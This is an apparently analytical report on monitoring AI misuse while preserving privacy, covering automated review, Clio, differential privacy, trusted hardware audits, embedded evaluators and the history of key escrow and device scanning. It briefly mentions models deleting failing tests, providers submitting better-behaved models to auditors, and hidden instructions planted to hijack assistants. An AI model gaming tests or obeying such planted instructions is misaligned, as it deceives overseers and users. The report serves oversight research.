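Automated review is best suited to credential theft, because the customer is the victim and wants to know, and its staff can quickly check whether a colleague sent the requests. Anthropic lists stolen credentials among the things EFS looks for. In the ShinyHunters case, a stolen key worked for about three weeks, and alerting the right company promptly could have ended the attack much earlier.

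Disabling one key is also less disruptive than suspending the customer, because it affects one program or employee instead of everyone. If it causes a hundredth of the disruption, it is worth doing to prevent a hundredth of the harm, even when most alerts are wrong. OpenAI receives a signal that could let it disable a key in the middle of the night. Under EFS, the response may have to wait until someone at the customer reads the flag.

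The main worry is that the thief may have stolen more than an AI key. Someone who has broken into a company's cloud account might be able to read the stored prompts, delete them and intercept the alert. Storing 30 days of prompts there also gives the thief more to find than ordinary ZDR would. A customer can keep the data in a separate account, prevent anyone from deleting it early, and send alerts to people who don't depend on that account. Gogia warns that zero retention moves the forensic work without removing it, and a small company may have no one to do that work.

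### A campaign across several customers

An attacker with keys stolen from six firms can send a few requests through each. In the earlier example, spreading 29 requests over six accounts leaves each account's odds of misuse near 1 to 13,000, so none would trigger an alarm. A provider that held all the text in one place could look for common wording or targets. Under customer-held keys, the text is split among six stores belonging to firms that have no reason to trust one another.

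OpenAI and Anthropic both cite coordination across accounts as a reason for monitoring. Their announcements explain how software can follow one customer's activity over time, but not how it would compare the text of customers who hold different keys. CORDE doesn't address this comparison either, because Shiina and colleagues chose not to consider combining data from several users.

The provider still has some evidence, since it can compare network addresses, account details and request times without opening any prompts. If each store also released a score for every session, not only an alert above some threshold, the provider could multiply the scores. For the six accounts, this would recover odds of 1.28 to 1 if the provider already knew that the sessions belonged together. But the stores would then leak information about every session, including the innocent ones that don't trigger alerts.

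Stores could instead compare fingerprints of particular items, such as a malicious program or a web domain that the attacker controls. This finds little beyond exact matches, and the espionage group in Anthropic's threat report rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. A more powerful option is to let one TEE decrypt data from several customers at once, look for a shared attacker, and release only an alert to those affected. This looks technically possible, but each firm would have to let its secrets pass through the same software as its rivals' secrets. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a banking security group spent months with Anthropic settling who holds the data and keys, what automated review can see, and when a person may look. Those banks had similar regulators and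 fears, and they were negotiating over their own data. A bank, a retailer and a hospital would find it harder to agree on joint analysis, and until such an agreement exists, central retention will remain better at catching this kind of attack.

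## Aggregate statistics and outside audits

Automated review looks for individual customers who may be misusing a model. A provider can also have software read many conversations and report only what large groups of users do, so that researchers or regulators can study the results without seeing anyone's chat. Because the software needs readable text, aggregation protects users' privacy from whoever reads the report, but not from the provider's own systems.

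### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described the tool that Anthropic built for this. An analyst picks a question, such as what task the user wants done, and the system then works through a sample of conversations:

1. A model answers the question for each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts similar meanings close together, and sorts nearby answers into groups.
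3. It drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. Without the second condition, one talkative user could fill a group alone.
4. A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and short description, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
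6. The system arranges the groups into a hierarchy that the analyst can browse.

The researchers tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The researchers also ran it on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

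Clio soon revealed abuse that nobody could have seen in a single chat. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, found a coordinated spam operation, and banned the accounts. Staff also used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing sexual role-play, and people reselling access to Claude.

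However, Anthropic made these discoveries with some privacy protections switched off. For safety investigations, it drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. The private version can show that a campaign exists, but stopping it requires finding out who is behind it. Both versions leave out trusted organisations with zero data retention, so neither would show a campaign run through those customers.

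Checking the safety classifiers fits better with privacy because it doesn't require identifying anyone. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score conversations for how worrying they were, then compared the average score for each group of conversations with how often the classifiers had flagged that group. The classifiers wrongly flagged combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters and requests for help with CVs, and they missed translations of sexually explicit text.

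### Letting outsiders ask the questions

Anthropic later applied Clio to more than four million conversations to learn which economic tasks people use Claude for, according to Liu, Cohen and colleagues in *Urania* (2025). It has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the nonprofit evaluator METR designed their own studies. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, and the researchers received only descriptions and counts of groups of conversations. The Stanford researchers found that in over half of conversations, people were delegating work that affects others or is hard to undo.

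Anthropic could object to a write-up only over users' privacy, its own confidential information, accuracy, or details that would help people break its rules. It removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study and told the researchers why. It shared most findings about misuse, but withheld descriptions of how users got around its safeguards.

These results are better for identifying kinds of behaviour than for measuring how common they are. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will find a problem in every conversation if the question requires it to name one. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. The 94% accuracy figure applies to topics, and the 2024 tests did not cover judgements about how the model behaved, which an overseer looking for misalignment would mostly want. Multiple-choice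 questions that include a "nothing notable" option give more dependable counts. But researchers who can't read the conversations have trouble spotting a badly worded question, and Anthropic withdrew one whole set of Oxford's results because it suspected that such a question had gone unnoticed.

Before publishing the data, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify any user in it. The team couldn't identify anyone, but it linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially.

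In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio to which they had added invented medical chats. An attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could extract that person's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and was almost never wrong. With Claude models running the system, the figure was 17%. In a run on 100,000 conversations, it fell to 2%, even though the attacker knew five symptoms.

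The attack requires adding conversations to the sample. Anthropic considers this possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward, partly because the company reveals a study's dates only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn the design in advance. The Imperial audit doesn't resolve this disagreement, because the team worked only from published results. Anthropic is probably right that the attack would be hard to carry out on its live system, but the data's privacy then depends on how much effort an attacker will make.

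### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what a result can reveal, however determined the attacker. Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one includes a particular person's record. A program M, which adds some randomness to its results, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

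and the same holds with x and x′ swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, including someone's record can make any result at most 1.105 times as likely. Anyone who sees the result learns very little about whether that person is in the data.

Suppose a provider publishes a weekly count of accounts that asked about a certain hacking tool. Each account adds at most 1 to the count. To get ε = 0.1, the provider adds random noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero with scale 1/ε = 10, which has a standard deviation of √2 × 10, or about 14. A campaign of five accounts is too small to distinguish from the noise, while a campaign of 5,000 raises the count by more than 350 standard deviations.

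The smallest campaign that an overseer could expect to notice lies somewhere between those sizes. The noise exceeds a positive number t with probability ½e^(−t/10). If the normal count is known exactly and the overseer accepts one false alarm in 1,000 weeks, the alarm threshold must be 10 × ln 500, or about 62, above normal. A campaign then needs 63 accounts for at least an even chance of setting off the alarm. Five accounts raise the chance of an alarm only from 0.1% to 0.165%.

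Better software can't remove this limit, because the guarantee that hides one innocent user also hides a small group of conspirators. Under the definition, five accounts together can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^0.5, or 1.65, which is exactly the increase in the example.

Averaging over 30 weeks reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 2.6, so five accounts that stay active throughout start to become detectable. But the privacy losses add up over the same period. An account that appears every week has a total ε of 3, which means its presence could make some set of results 20 times as likely.

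### Urania and PrivCert

Clio produces written descriptions, which are harder to add noise to than numbers. Urania, from Google Research, addresses this by keeping the conversations away from the model that writes the final summary. It groups conversations with a differentially private clustering method and adds noise to the group sizes. A model then picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the summary receives only the most frequent keywords, so it has no private text to leak even if it fails to follow its instructions.

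Liu and colleagues compared Urania's topics with those from a simplified, non-private version of Clio. Urania captured 72% of the Clio topics with the loosest privacy settings but only 8% with the strictest, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. The loosest settings give a total ε of 17, including the privacy loss from building the keyword list. This allows a factor of e^17, or about 24 million, which is almost no formal protection, although real leakage may be far smaller. The strictest settings give a total of 5, which still allows a factor of 148. The guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each user, so it is much weaker for someone with 20 conversations.

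Google now uses Urania on real traffic. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes applying it to requests for Google's Nano Banana image generator, because users' images are among the most private things they upload.

An overseer often needs to know which attributes occur together. According to *SHIP* (2026), which describes a later privacy-preserving method, earlier work mostly releases counts for one attribute at a time. From such counts, an overseer might learn that new accounts and questions about hacking had both increased, but not whether the new accounts were asking the questions.

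Noise can also produce findings about nothing. If an empty group passes Urania's size test by chance, the system gives it random keywords, and a model writes a plausible summary of conversations that never took place. Takahashi and Hiraoka (2026), in *PrivCert*, tackle this problem by attaching evidence to each statement. Their main method draws up candidate statements without looking at the private data. For each one it measures f, the share of records that support the statement, adds noise Z, and subtracts a safety margin τ. It releases the statement only if

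f + Z − τ ≥ θ

where θ is the minimum support required. The margin is large enough that Z exceeds it with probability at most β, so a statement without enough support gets through with at most that probability.

Takahashi and Hiraoka tested PrivCert on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, requiring 5% support and setting β at 5% and the total ε at 10. Of the statements PrivCert released, 1.4% lacked support, compared with 62% to 73% for three other private methods of generating text. Takahashi and Hiraoka caution against treating this as a general ranking. At ε = 1, PrivCert released only 5% of its candidates, and 30% of those lacked support. Each unsupported candidate still had only about a 2% chance of being released, but there were many of them, and the noise prevented the release of most supported ones.

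They also prove a limit that applies to the hacking-tool example. Any method with δ = 0 that releases unsupported statements with probability at most β needs at least

(1/ε) × ln(1/(2β))

supporting records beyond the largest unsupported count before release becomes as likely as not. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, this comes to 63 after rounding up, so the simple alarm above already does as well as possible.

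Looking for many kinds of misuse at once makes each kind harder to detect. If an overseer asks 100 questions about misuse with the same total ε, each question gets 0.001, and a campaign needs 6,215 accounts for an even chance of detection. The campaign of 5,000 accounts that stood out clearly before would now have a 15% chance of being detected. The overseer can avoid splitting the privacy budget if each account counts towards only one question, but a serious attacker may well ask the AI about several things.

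### What shows up in a total

Aggregate methods are good at finding mass campaigns, faulty classifiers and sudden changes after a new model comes out. They are particularly well suited to detecting misalignment. If each of a million accounts contributes one coding task, and a new model deletes failing tests in one task out of 500 instead of one in 5,000, the count rises from 200 to 2,000. That increase is too large for the noise to mask, and detecting it doesn't require knowing whose tests were deleted.

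Aggregate statistics can show a provider a lot about its spam problem, but they are poor at finding one person planning a biological attack, or a thief sending a few requests through each of six stolen keys. A provider that relied on them alone would know very little about its most dangerous users. Tamkin and colleagues concede that Clio is no use for a single case of extreme misuse, even though such a case could matter more than any campaign. A clean report also can't prove that something isn't happening.

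### Checking a provider's claims without its data

A regulator who reads an aggregate report still has to trust the provider to have counted honestly. In 2020 Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues proposed a framework for such situations called structured transparency, which aims to let people use data for an agreed purpose and nothing else. Suppose the regulator wants to know how often a model helped users with hacking. The framework breaks the problem into five parts:

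- **Input privacy:** the regulator gets an answer without seeing the conversations.
- **Output privacy:** nobody can work out a conversation from the answer. Differential privacy provides this.
- **Input verification:** the regulator can check that the logs are genuine and complete.
- **Output verification:** the regulator can check that the agreed calculation produced the answer.
- **Flow governance:** the parties settle who can change these rules.

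A trusted execution environment (TEE), the sealed hardware described earlier, can help with several of these. In an "attestable audit", an evaluator's test questions and a provider's model go into the same TEE. Only the scores and a signed record of which model and tests produced them come out, so the provider can't train on the questions and the evaluator can't copy the model. The evaluator should also check that the model's fingerprint matches that of the model customers use, because the provider could otherwise submit a better-behaved version.

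*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies the idea to funding agencies that use AI to score research proposals. Each score comes with a signed record of the original proposal, the cleaned-up text that the model read, the model and the scoring rules. A rejected applicant could have an auditor confirm that the agency used its declared rules and didn't alter the proposal. The record can't show that the score was fair. An AI safety audit has the same limitation, because a TEE will certify even a useless test.

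Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the chip, because they let a provider prove that a calculation ran correctly without revealing the model or the data. Bicakci considers them too computationally demanding for models with tens of billions of parameters.

Neither technique reveals whether the provider left something out of the logs. The provider could send the auditor a daily list of request fingerprints, like those suggested earlier for catching deletions. The auditor could then pick requests at random and have a TEE confirm that each went through the safety classifier, without reading any of them. If one request in 1,000 had skipped the classifier, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one that did. But this works only if the provider fingerprints every request.

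Gloria Z (2026) argues in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that preventing misuse may not require anyone to collect users' chats. A rule could instead require every request to pass through access controls, safety filters and audit logging before reaching a model, and attestation could show an auditor that the servers run this software unaltered. Gloria Z wrote the essay during a technical governance fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but it doesn't necessarily represent the institute's view.

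Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use attestation to reassure customers, and an auditor would carry out much the same check as a customer's phone does. Governments could therefore build on equipment that companies have their own commercial reasons to buy.

Gloria Z thinks the biggest obstacle is auditing the hardware, since outsiders have few ways to confirm that a chip contains only what its maker describes. The largest models also don't fit in one trusted execution environment (TEE), and companies want to keep parts of their software secret from auditors. Even with perfect hardware, a filter stops only what it recognises, and the rule can't cover open-weight models on machines outside the scheme. Finding out whether the required checks work takes testing, or people with wider access.

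Someone must also decide what the filters block. A government that could make every server run a biological weapons filter could use the same system to block political criticism, and the attestation would look just as sound. Adding another authority doesn't solve this, because someone would have to oversee that authority too. It is better to require several independent parties to approve each change and to publish the filter's fingerprint, so that more people would have to cooperate to make a secret change. The approving parties would still have to inspect the filter itself.

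### Evaluators inside the company

People with broad access can look into things that nobody thought to put in a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught problems such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. The risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover everywhere it uses a model.

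For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tested companies' most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. The companies decided which non-public information METR could publish. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had gone further, giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto a report. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

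OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
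| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Scope | Access similar to an employee's | Whether models try to undermine alignment or control, during training, testing and internal use | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| What the company can hold back | Narrow redactions, but no veto | Confidential information; it can also ask for a delay | The same |
| Freedom to publish | Publishes its own reports | Publishes its findings and can explain the limits of its access | Publishes its findings |

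NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot's terms as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's 12 September promise. OpenAI says the pilot meets its commitments under a White House accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible.

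Under the narrower scope, an evaluator may examine only the company's tests and can't find out whether its monitors miss part of its traffic. Apollo's right to describe the limits of its work partly makes up for this, because readers can judge how much to trust a clean report. Anthropic's arrangement is stronger on paper, but a company that can redact anything still has some control over what the public learns. Evaluators could show the extent of that control by stating how much of each report the company removed, as Anthropic did with its usage data.

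Embedded evaluators don't have to reduce customers' privacy much. Apollo and Transluce are studying models in training, in tests and in OpenAI's own use, so most of what they see belongs to the company. For the same reason, they can do more about hidden reasoning than about deleted logs or sealed servers. An evaluator working inside a provider can't read customer prompts that the provider itself can't read.

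Both companies chose their evaluators, and METR works with both. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners answer to a government agency, and the bank can't ask them to leave.

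## Key escrow, device scanning and lawful access

Governments had trouble reading encrypted phone calls and messages long before AI companies began sealing their servers. Since the early 1990s, governments have mostly proposed two ways to preserve lawful access, the power of authorities to obtain readable data under legal process. Key escrow gives a third party a copy or share of a decryption key for use under set conditions. Client-side scanning checks content on the user's device before encryption or after decryption.

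### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary phone calls. The US government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed a chip that would encrypt calls but let the government decrypt them. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented this Clipper chip as part of a voluntary programme that would protect privacy without giving police any new powers.

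Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, explains the design. Each chip had a serial number and its own secret "unit key". Two government agencies, one in the Treasury and one in the Commerce Department, each held a share of that key. A wiretap would have worked like this:

1. Two devices agree on a new key for the call. Each sends a short data field containing its serial number and a copy of the call's key, encrypted with its unit key.
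2. The police record this field along with the call, and unlock it with a key common to all the chips.
3. They take the serial number and proof of legal authority to both agencies, and each agency hands over its share.
4. The two shares together give the unit key, which decrypts the call's key, which decrypts the call.

The shares combine by exclusive-or, an operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose a toy unit key is 1011 and the first share is a random string, 0110. The second share must be 1101, because 0110 and 1101 combine to give 1011. Either share alone fits all 16 possible keys equally well, so a corrupt official at one agency learns nothing about the key from that agency's share.

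AT&T was the only company to build a full product around the Clipper chip, and the government agreed to buy many units. In 1994 Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, found that users could keep the strong encryption while disabling the government's access. Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed anyway, because a database of everyone's keys was an obvious target for spies, criminals had no reason to choose a product the government had promised to decrypt, and Clipper needed special hardware just as software encryption was becoming almost free. By the end of the decade the government had given up on escrow and relaxed its export rules on encryption.

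Encryption hindered the police less than they had feared. They encountered it in six of the 3,194 legal wiretaps in the US in 2010, and it blocked none of them. This evidence is weaker now because messaging apps began encrypting end to end by default after 2010.

### Splitting a key among several holders

With Clipper's exclusive-or split, nobody can recover the key if either agency loses its share. The cryptographer Adi Shamir had published a method in 1979 that can tolerate lost shares. The designer chooses how many holders there are and how many of them must cooperate to recover the key.

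Suppose that the secret is the number 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The designer picks a random multiplier, here 3, and calculates

f(x) = 7 + 3x modulo 11

where "modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11.

| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 3 = 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 + 6 = 13, remainder 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 + 9 = 16, remainder 5 | 5 |

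The shares lie on a straight line, and any two points determine a line. Holders 2 and 3 subtract their shares to find the multiplier, 5 − 2 = 3. They then subtract twice the multiplier from holder 2's share to find the secret, 2 − (2 × 3) = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Holders 1 and 2 find the same multiplier, 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11, and the same secret, 10 − 3 = 7. Holder 1 alone knows only that the secret and the multiplier add up to 10 modulo 11. Every secret from 0 to 10 has exactly one multiplier that fits, so the share reveals nothing about the secret. Real systems use much larger numbers, and curves instead of lines when more than two holders have to agree.

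Splitting a key works well against one corrupt or careless holder. If each holder independently has a 5% chance of leaking its share in a given year, a 2-of-3 scheme has a 0.7% chance of leaking the key, compared with 5% for a single escrow agent. If each holder also has a 5% chance of losing its share, the key becomes unrecoverable in 0.7% of cases, compared with almost 10% for a two-way split like Clipper's.

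The holders of a split key are not independent if one government can give orders to all of them. Each holder also stores a share for every user, so a thief who breaks into two databases gets everyone's keys. Splitting keys does not settle which governments may demand access. A company that can comply with an American warrant will get demands from every other country where it does business.

### Keys under doormats

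By 2015 American and British officials were calling for access again, this time to encrypted messages and phones. In *Keys Under Doormats*, Neumann (2015) and 14 other computer scientists, including Blaze and Green, opposed this, arguing that nobody knew how to build "exceptional access" on this scale without making everyone less secure. They did not object to lawful surveillance in principle.

One reason was that escrow conflicts with forward secrecy, the practice of discarding each key after use. An escrowed key has to be kept, so anyone who stole it could read old messages. Another was complexity. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to build and test the access feature, and outsiders would struggle to find its faults because police would use it secretly.

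Stored keys also attract thieves. Chinese agents had already broken into a Google database of surveillance targets, presumably to learn which of their own people the US was watching. Security engineers normally keep valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, but police want quick access, which makes both precautions impractical. This is a serious problem for the 2-of-3 scheme, because much of its protection comes from making access slow.

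Neumann and the co-authors thought that jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle. If a British developer's app has users in China, must the developer give Chinese police access? The question is no longer hypothetical, because China's Counter-Terrorism Law requires telecom and internet companies to help with decryption (*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, 2026).

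Governments usually reply that a judge can authorise a search of a suspect's home, car or parcels, so messages should be no different. That is a good argument that access can be legitimate, but not that anyone can build it safely. Levy and Robinson (2018) addressed the technical question in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*. Both were senior officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, but they agreed with some of the critics' case. They called a global key escrow system under government control "catastrophically dumb", accepted that police can't expect access every time, and wanted a person at the company to carry out each request.

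Levy and Robinson's alternative was for the company to silently add a police officer to a suspect's chat. The messages would stay end-to-end encrypted, but the officer could decrypt them too. The company already decides which devices belong to which user, so it would mainly have to suppress the notification that someone had joined. They argued that users already trust the company not to do this, or not to send them a malicious update, so the right test is whether an access scheme makes abuse more likely than it is today.

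Critics called this the "ghost" proposal. The *Coalition Letter to GCHQ on Ghost Proposal* (2019) replied that it would undermine the systems that let users verify who they are talking to, and would create new vulnerabilities and opportunities for abuse.

Levy and Robinson's test is fair, and their proposal avoids the worst feature of escrow because there is no store of keys to steal. But it probably still fails the test, because a dishonest employee or an intruder can do more with an existing hidden-participant feature than with one they would have to build and hide from their colleagues. The Salt Typhoon hackers exploited this kind of ready-made access.

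### Scanning before encryption

Client-side scanning needs no spare key because it examines content while the content is still readable. Apple announced the best-known design in August 2021. Before photos were uploaded to iCloud, an iPhone would have checked them against fingerprints of known child abuse images, which were meant to match even after changes such as resizing. The phone would have attached an encrypted voucher to each photo but could not have determined whether the photo matched.

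Apple's design used secret sharing to avoid acting on a single match. Each matching photo would have given Apple one share of a key, and Apple could have rebuilt the key and opened the vouchers for those photos only after about 30 matches. A person would then have checked the matches before reporting the account. If an innocent photo has a one-in-a-million chance of matching and errors are independent, someone with 100,000 innocent photos has about a 10% chance of at least one false match but practically no chance of 30. The threshold doesn't protect people against someone who deliberately sends them harmless-looking pictures designed to match.

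Apple paused the plan within weeks, after protests, and abandoned it in December 2022. In between, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) argued in *Bugs in our Pockets* that client-side scanning can fail, that criminals can evade it, and that whoever controls it can abuse it, while its help to the police is doubtful at best. They also rejected the idea that running the scan on the user's device makes it safer. Unlike a wiretap on a suspect, a scanner runs on everyone's phone, and the owners can't tell what it searches for.

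The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection charity, has replied that matching known images is effective, already in use and compatible with privacy. The charity is largely right about accuracy, but it is harder to answer the objection that the same software would work just as well with a list of banned political posters. Users would have to trust whoever compiles the list of abuse images, because publishing the images for people to check would be a crime.

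### Britain, Apple and the EU in 2026

Britain's dispute with Apple concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud feature that keeps the encryption keys on users' devices so that Apple can't read what they store. The government served Apple with a technical capability notice, a secret order to maintain the ability to help investigators. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature from British users. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain later narrowed the demand to UK users and that Apple went back to a tribunal to fight the new version.

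On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed that the notice existed, ending almost two years of official refusal to admit it, according to Martin's *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (2026). That refusal went against the advice of the government's own experts, Levy and Robinson, who had called transparency "essential". The tribunal hasn't decided whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing is likely in the first half of 2027. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that people outside Britain could still turn on the feature in late November.

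The British government says the notice "simply requires" Apple to keep helping as it always has. The government needed no escrow agency, because a company that holds its customers' keys can already respond to a warrant. But British users lost protection against anyone who breaks into Apple's systems, as well as against the police.

The EU debate is about scanning. The European Commission's 2022 proposal for a regulation on child sexual abuse, which critics call "Chat Control", would have covered encrypted messages. In November 2025 the member states agreed on a version without compulsory scanning. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a critic who saw this version as putting indirect pressure on companies to scan "voluntarily". By June 2026 negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude end-to-end encrypted content. A temporary law adopted in July also excludes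 encrypted messages, but lets companies scan unencrypted ones until April 2028.

The remaining disagreement is about whom to scan. In *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, Meister (2026) summed it up as a choice between letting services voluntarily scan all users and requiring them to scan suspects. Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that a sixth round of talks in late September failed to resolve this. According to a leaked German cable from November, at least nine governments want companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming (adults approaching children online to abuse them). The Parliament wants searches only for known images, aimed at particular users and approved in advance. Negotiators were due to meet again on 8 December.

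The Commission's roadmap on lawful access, published in June 2025, goes well beyond child abuse to cover data retention, interception, forensics and decryption. The Commission also promised a separate technology roadmap in 2026 to look for ways of reaching encrypted data without weakening security, and it aims to give Europol, the EU's police agency, better decryption tools from 2030. Neumann and the co-authors had asked governments to publish concrete technical requirements first, so that experts could look for weaknesses. The June document lists aims but doesn't choose a mechanism, so experts have little to examine.

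### How a chatbot differs from a messaging app

A messaging app only has to carry messages between users, but a hosted chatbot's provider is a party to the conversation and needs no escrowed key to read it. The objection that access would force engineers to undo good security is therefore weak for an ordinary chatbot. It is much stronger for a service built to keep its operator from reading requests, such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute, where an escrow requirement would mean keeping requests that Apple designed the system to delete.

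The objection about concentrated targets applies to both. Neumann and the co-authors explicitly extended it to systems that give police direct access to readable data, and an automated police portal into a chatbot's logs would be one. The provider's being a party to the conversation does not justify letting the police listen in, just as a doctor's being a party to a conversation with a patient would not.

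A model can also refuse to write instructions for making a bomb, even inside a sealed server, without revealing who asked. An encrypted messaging app would deliver the same instructions because it can't recognise them. Governments want access to messages partly because they have no other way to intervene, so their argument is weaker when the service can prevent some of the harm itself. Refusal doesn't help when each request looks harmless, or after a user has talked the model into cooperating, so investigators would still want records.

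The difference between chatbots and messaging shrinks once people give an assistant access to their messages, a concern Green raises in *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*. Detecting grooming or hate speech requires software that understands conversations. Companies have been reluctant to build this for governments but are now building it voluntarily, as a product. Once a capable assistant can read everything on a phone, the police could ask it whether the owner has abuse images or is cheating on tax. The only remaining question would be who is allowed to talk to the model, whether it ran on the phone or in a sealed server.

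The assistant could report far more innocent people than criminals, which is a problem even for those who might accept this scheme because no officer would read anything the assistant hadn't flagged. Suppose that a country has 50 million phones and 5,000 of their owners are committing a certain crime. An assistant that identifies 99% of the criminals and wrongly accuses only 0.1% of everyone else would report 4,950 criminals and about 50,000 innocent people. More than nine out of ten reports would be wrong, and the police would have to search through the private lives of everyone reported to find out which.

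### Comparing safety review with device scanning

Automated safety review of AI systems resembles client-side scanning more closely on some points than on others.

| | Automated review of AI chats | Client-side scanning of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What users send to one company's model, including anything an assistant reads for them | Photos or messages on every device that runs the scanner |
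| Consent | Customers accept it in the terms of service; the people who write to them don't | Users have little choice if the law or the phone's maker imposes it |
| Result of a match | Often a refusal or a warning; sometimes an alert, a ban or a report | Usually a report to the company or the authorities |
| How it can expand | Someone rewrites the description of a forbidden category | Someone adds to the list of images, or replaces the list with a classifier |

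Review of ordinary chats rests on much stronger consent than device scanning does. A business that signs up for OpenAI's Private Safety Processing knows that software will examine its prompts, and it can choose another provider. A consumer has less bargaining power but can use another chatbot or a local model. Changing phones to escape a scanner is harder, and it is pointless if the law requires a scanner on every phone.

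AI review looks worse than fingerprint matching on scope creep. Fingerprint matching can find only copies of listed images, while a language model can look for any subject someone can describe. Adding one sentence to its instructions could extend the search to tax evasion or criticism of the government. Politicians do ask for such additions. Green recalls an amendment to a British bill that covered images of migrants crossing the Channel in small boats.

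Reporting matters most when the assistant handles other people's words. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a group chat in which a friend mentions buying drugs. The provider's classifier scans the friend's message, but the friend never agreed to the provider's terms and may not know the assistant exists. If the classifier reports the friend, it has the same effect as client-side scanning on someone who thought the chat was encrypted.

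A sensible limit would be to base reports on what users ask the assistant to do, not on what it reads. The classifier would still need to read incoming messages, because some contain hidden instructions meant to hijack the assistant, but it could ignore those instructions or warn only the user. Some serious crimes would go unreported. Without the limit, though, one person's assistant could remove the protection of encryption for everyone who writes to them.

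### Escrow for agents and their logs

The nearest thing to escrow for AI agents is a Chinese system that links each agent to a person. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, described it before its launch, which they expected in the third quarter of 2026. It escrows identity and leaves the agents' messages alone:

1. A person proves who they are to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The service sends a reference number, without the name, to the State Information Center (SIC), part of the government's planning agency.
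2. SIC links the reference number to the public key of each agent that the person registers.
3. When an agent uses a service that demands accountability, it proves that a verified person stands behind it without showing who. The service keeps the proof.
4. If the agent causes harm, a legal authority orders SIC to hand over the reference number, then orders the ministry to match it to a name.

Registration was voluntary when He and colleagues wrote. Agent networks lack a reliable way to trace an anonymous agent to someone a court can hold responsible, and the system would supply one. It also hides that person from every company the agent deals with, and a thief who broke into only one of the two agencies couldn't connect agents to names.

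He and his colleagues, some of whom work for the bodies that run the system, acknowledge its weaknesses. Someone can pay a stranger to register an agent. A victim can't find out who is responsible without going through the authorities. Nobody tells people that the authorities have identified them, and no oversight body can combine the two agencies' records to check for abuse. Above all, the system has no technical protection against a state that orders both agencies to cooperate. Clipper also relied on two agencies of one government.

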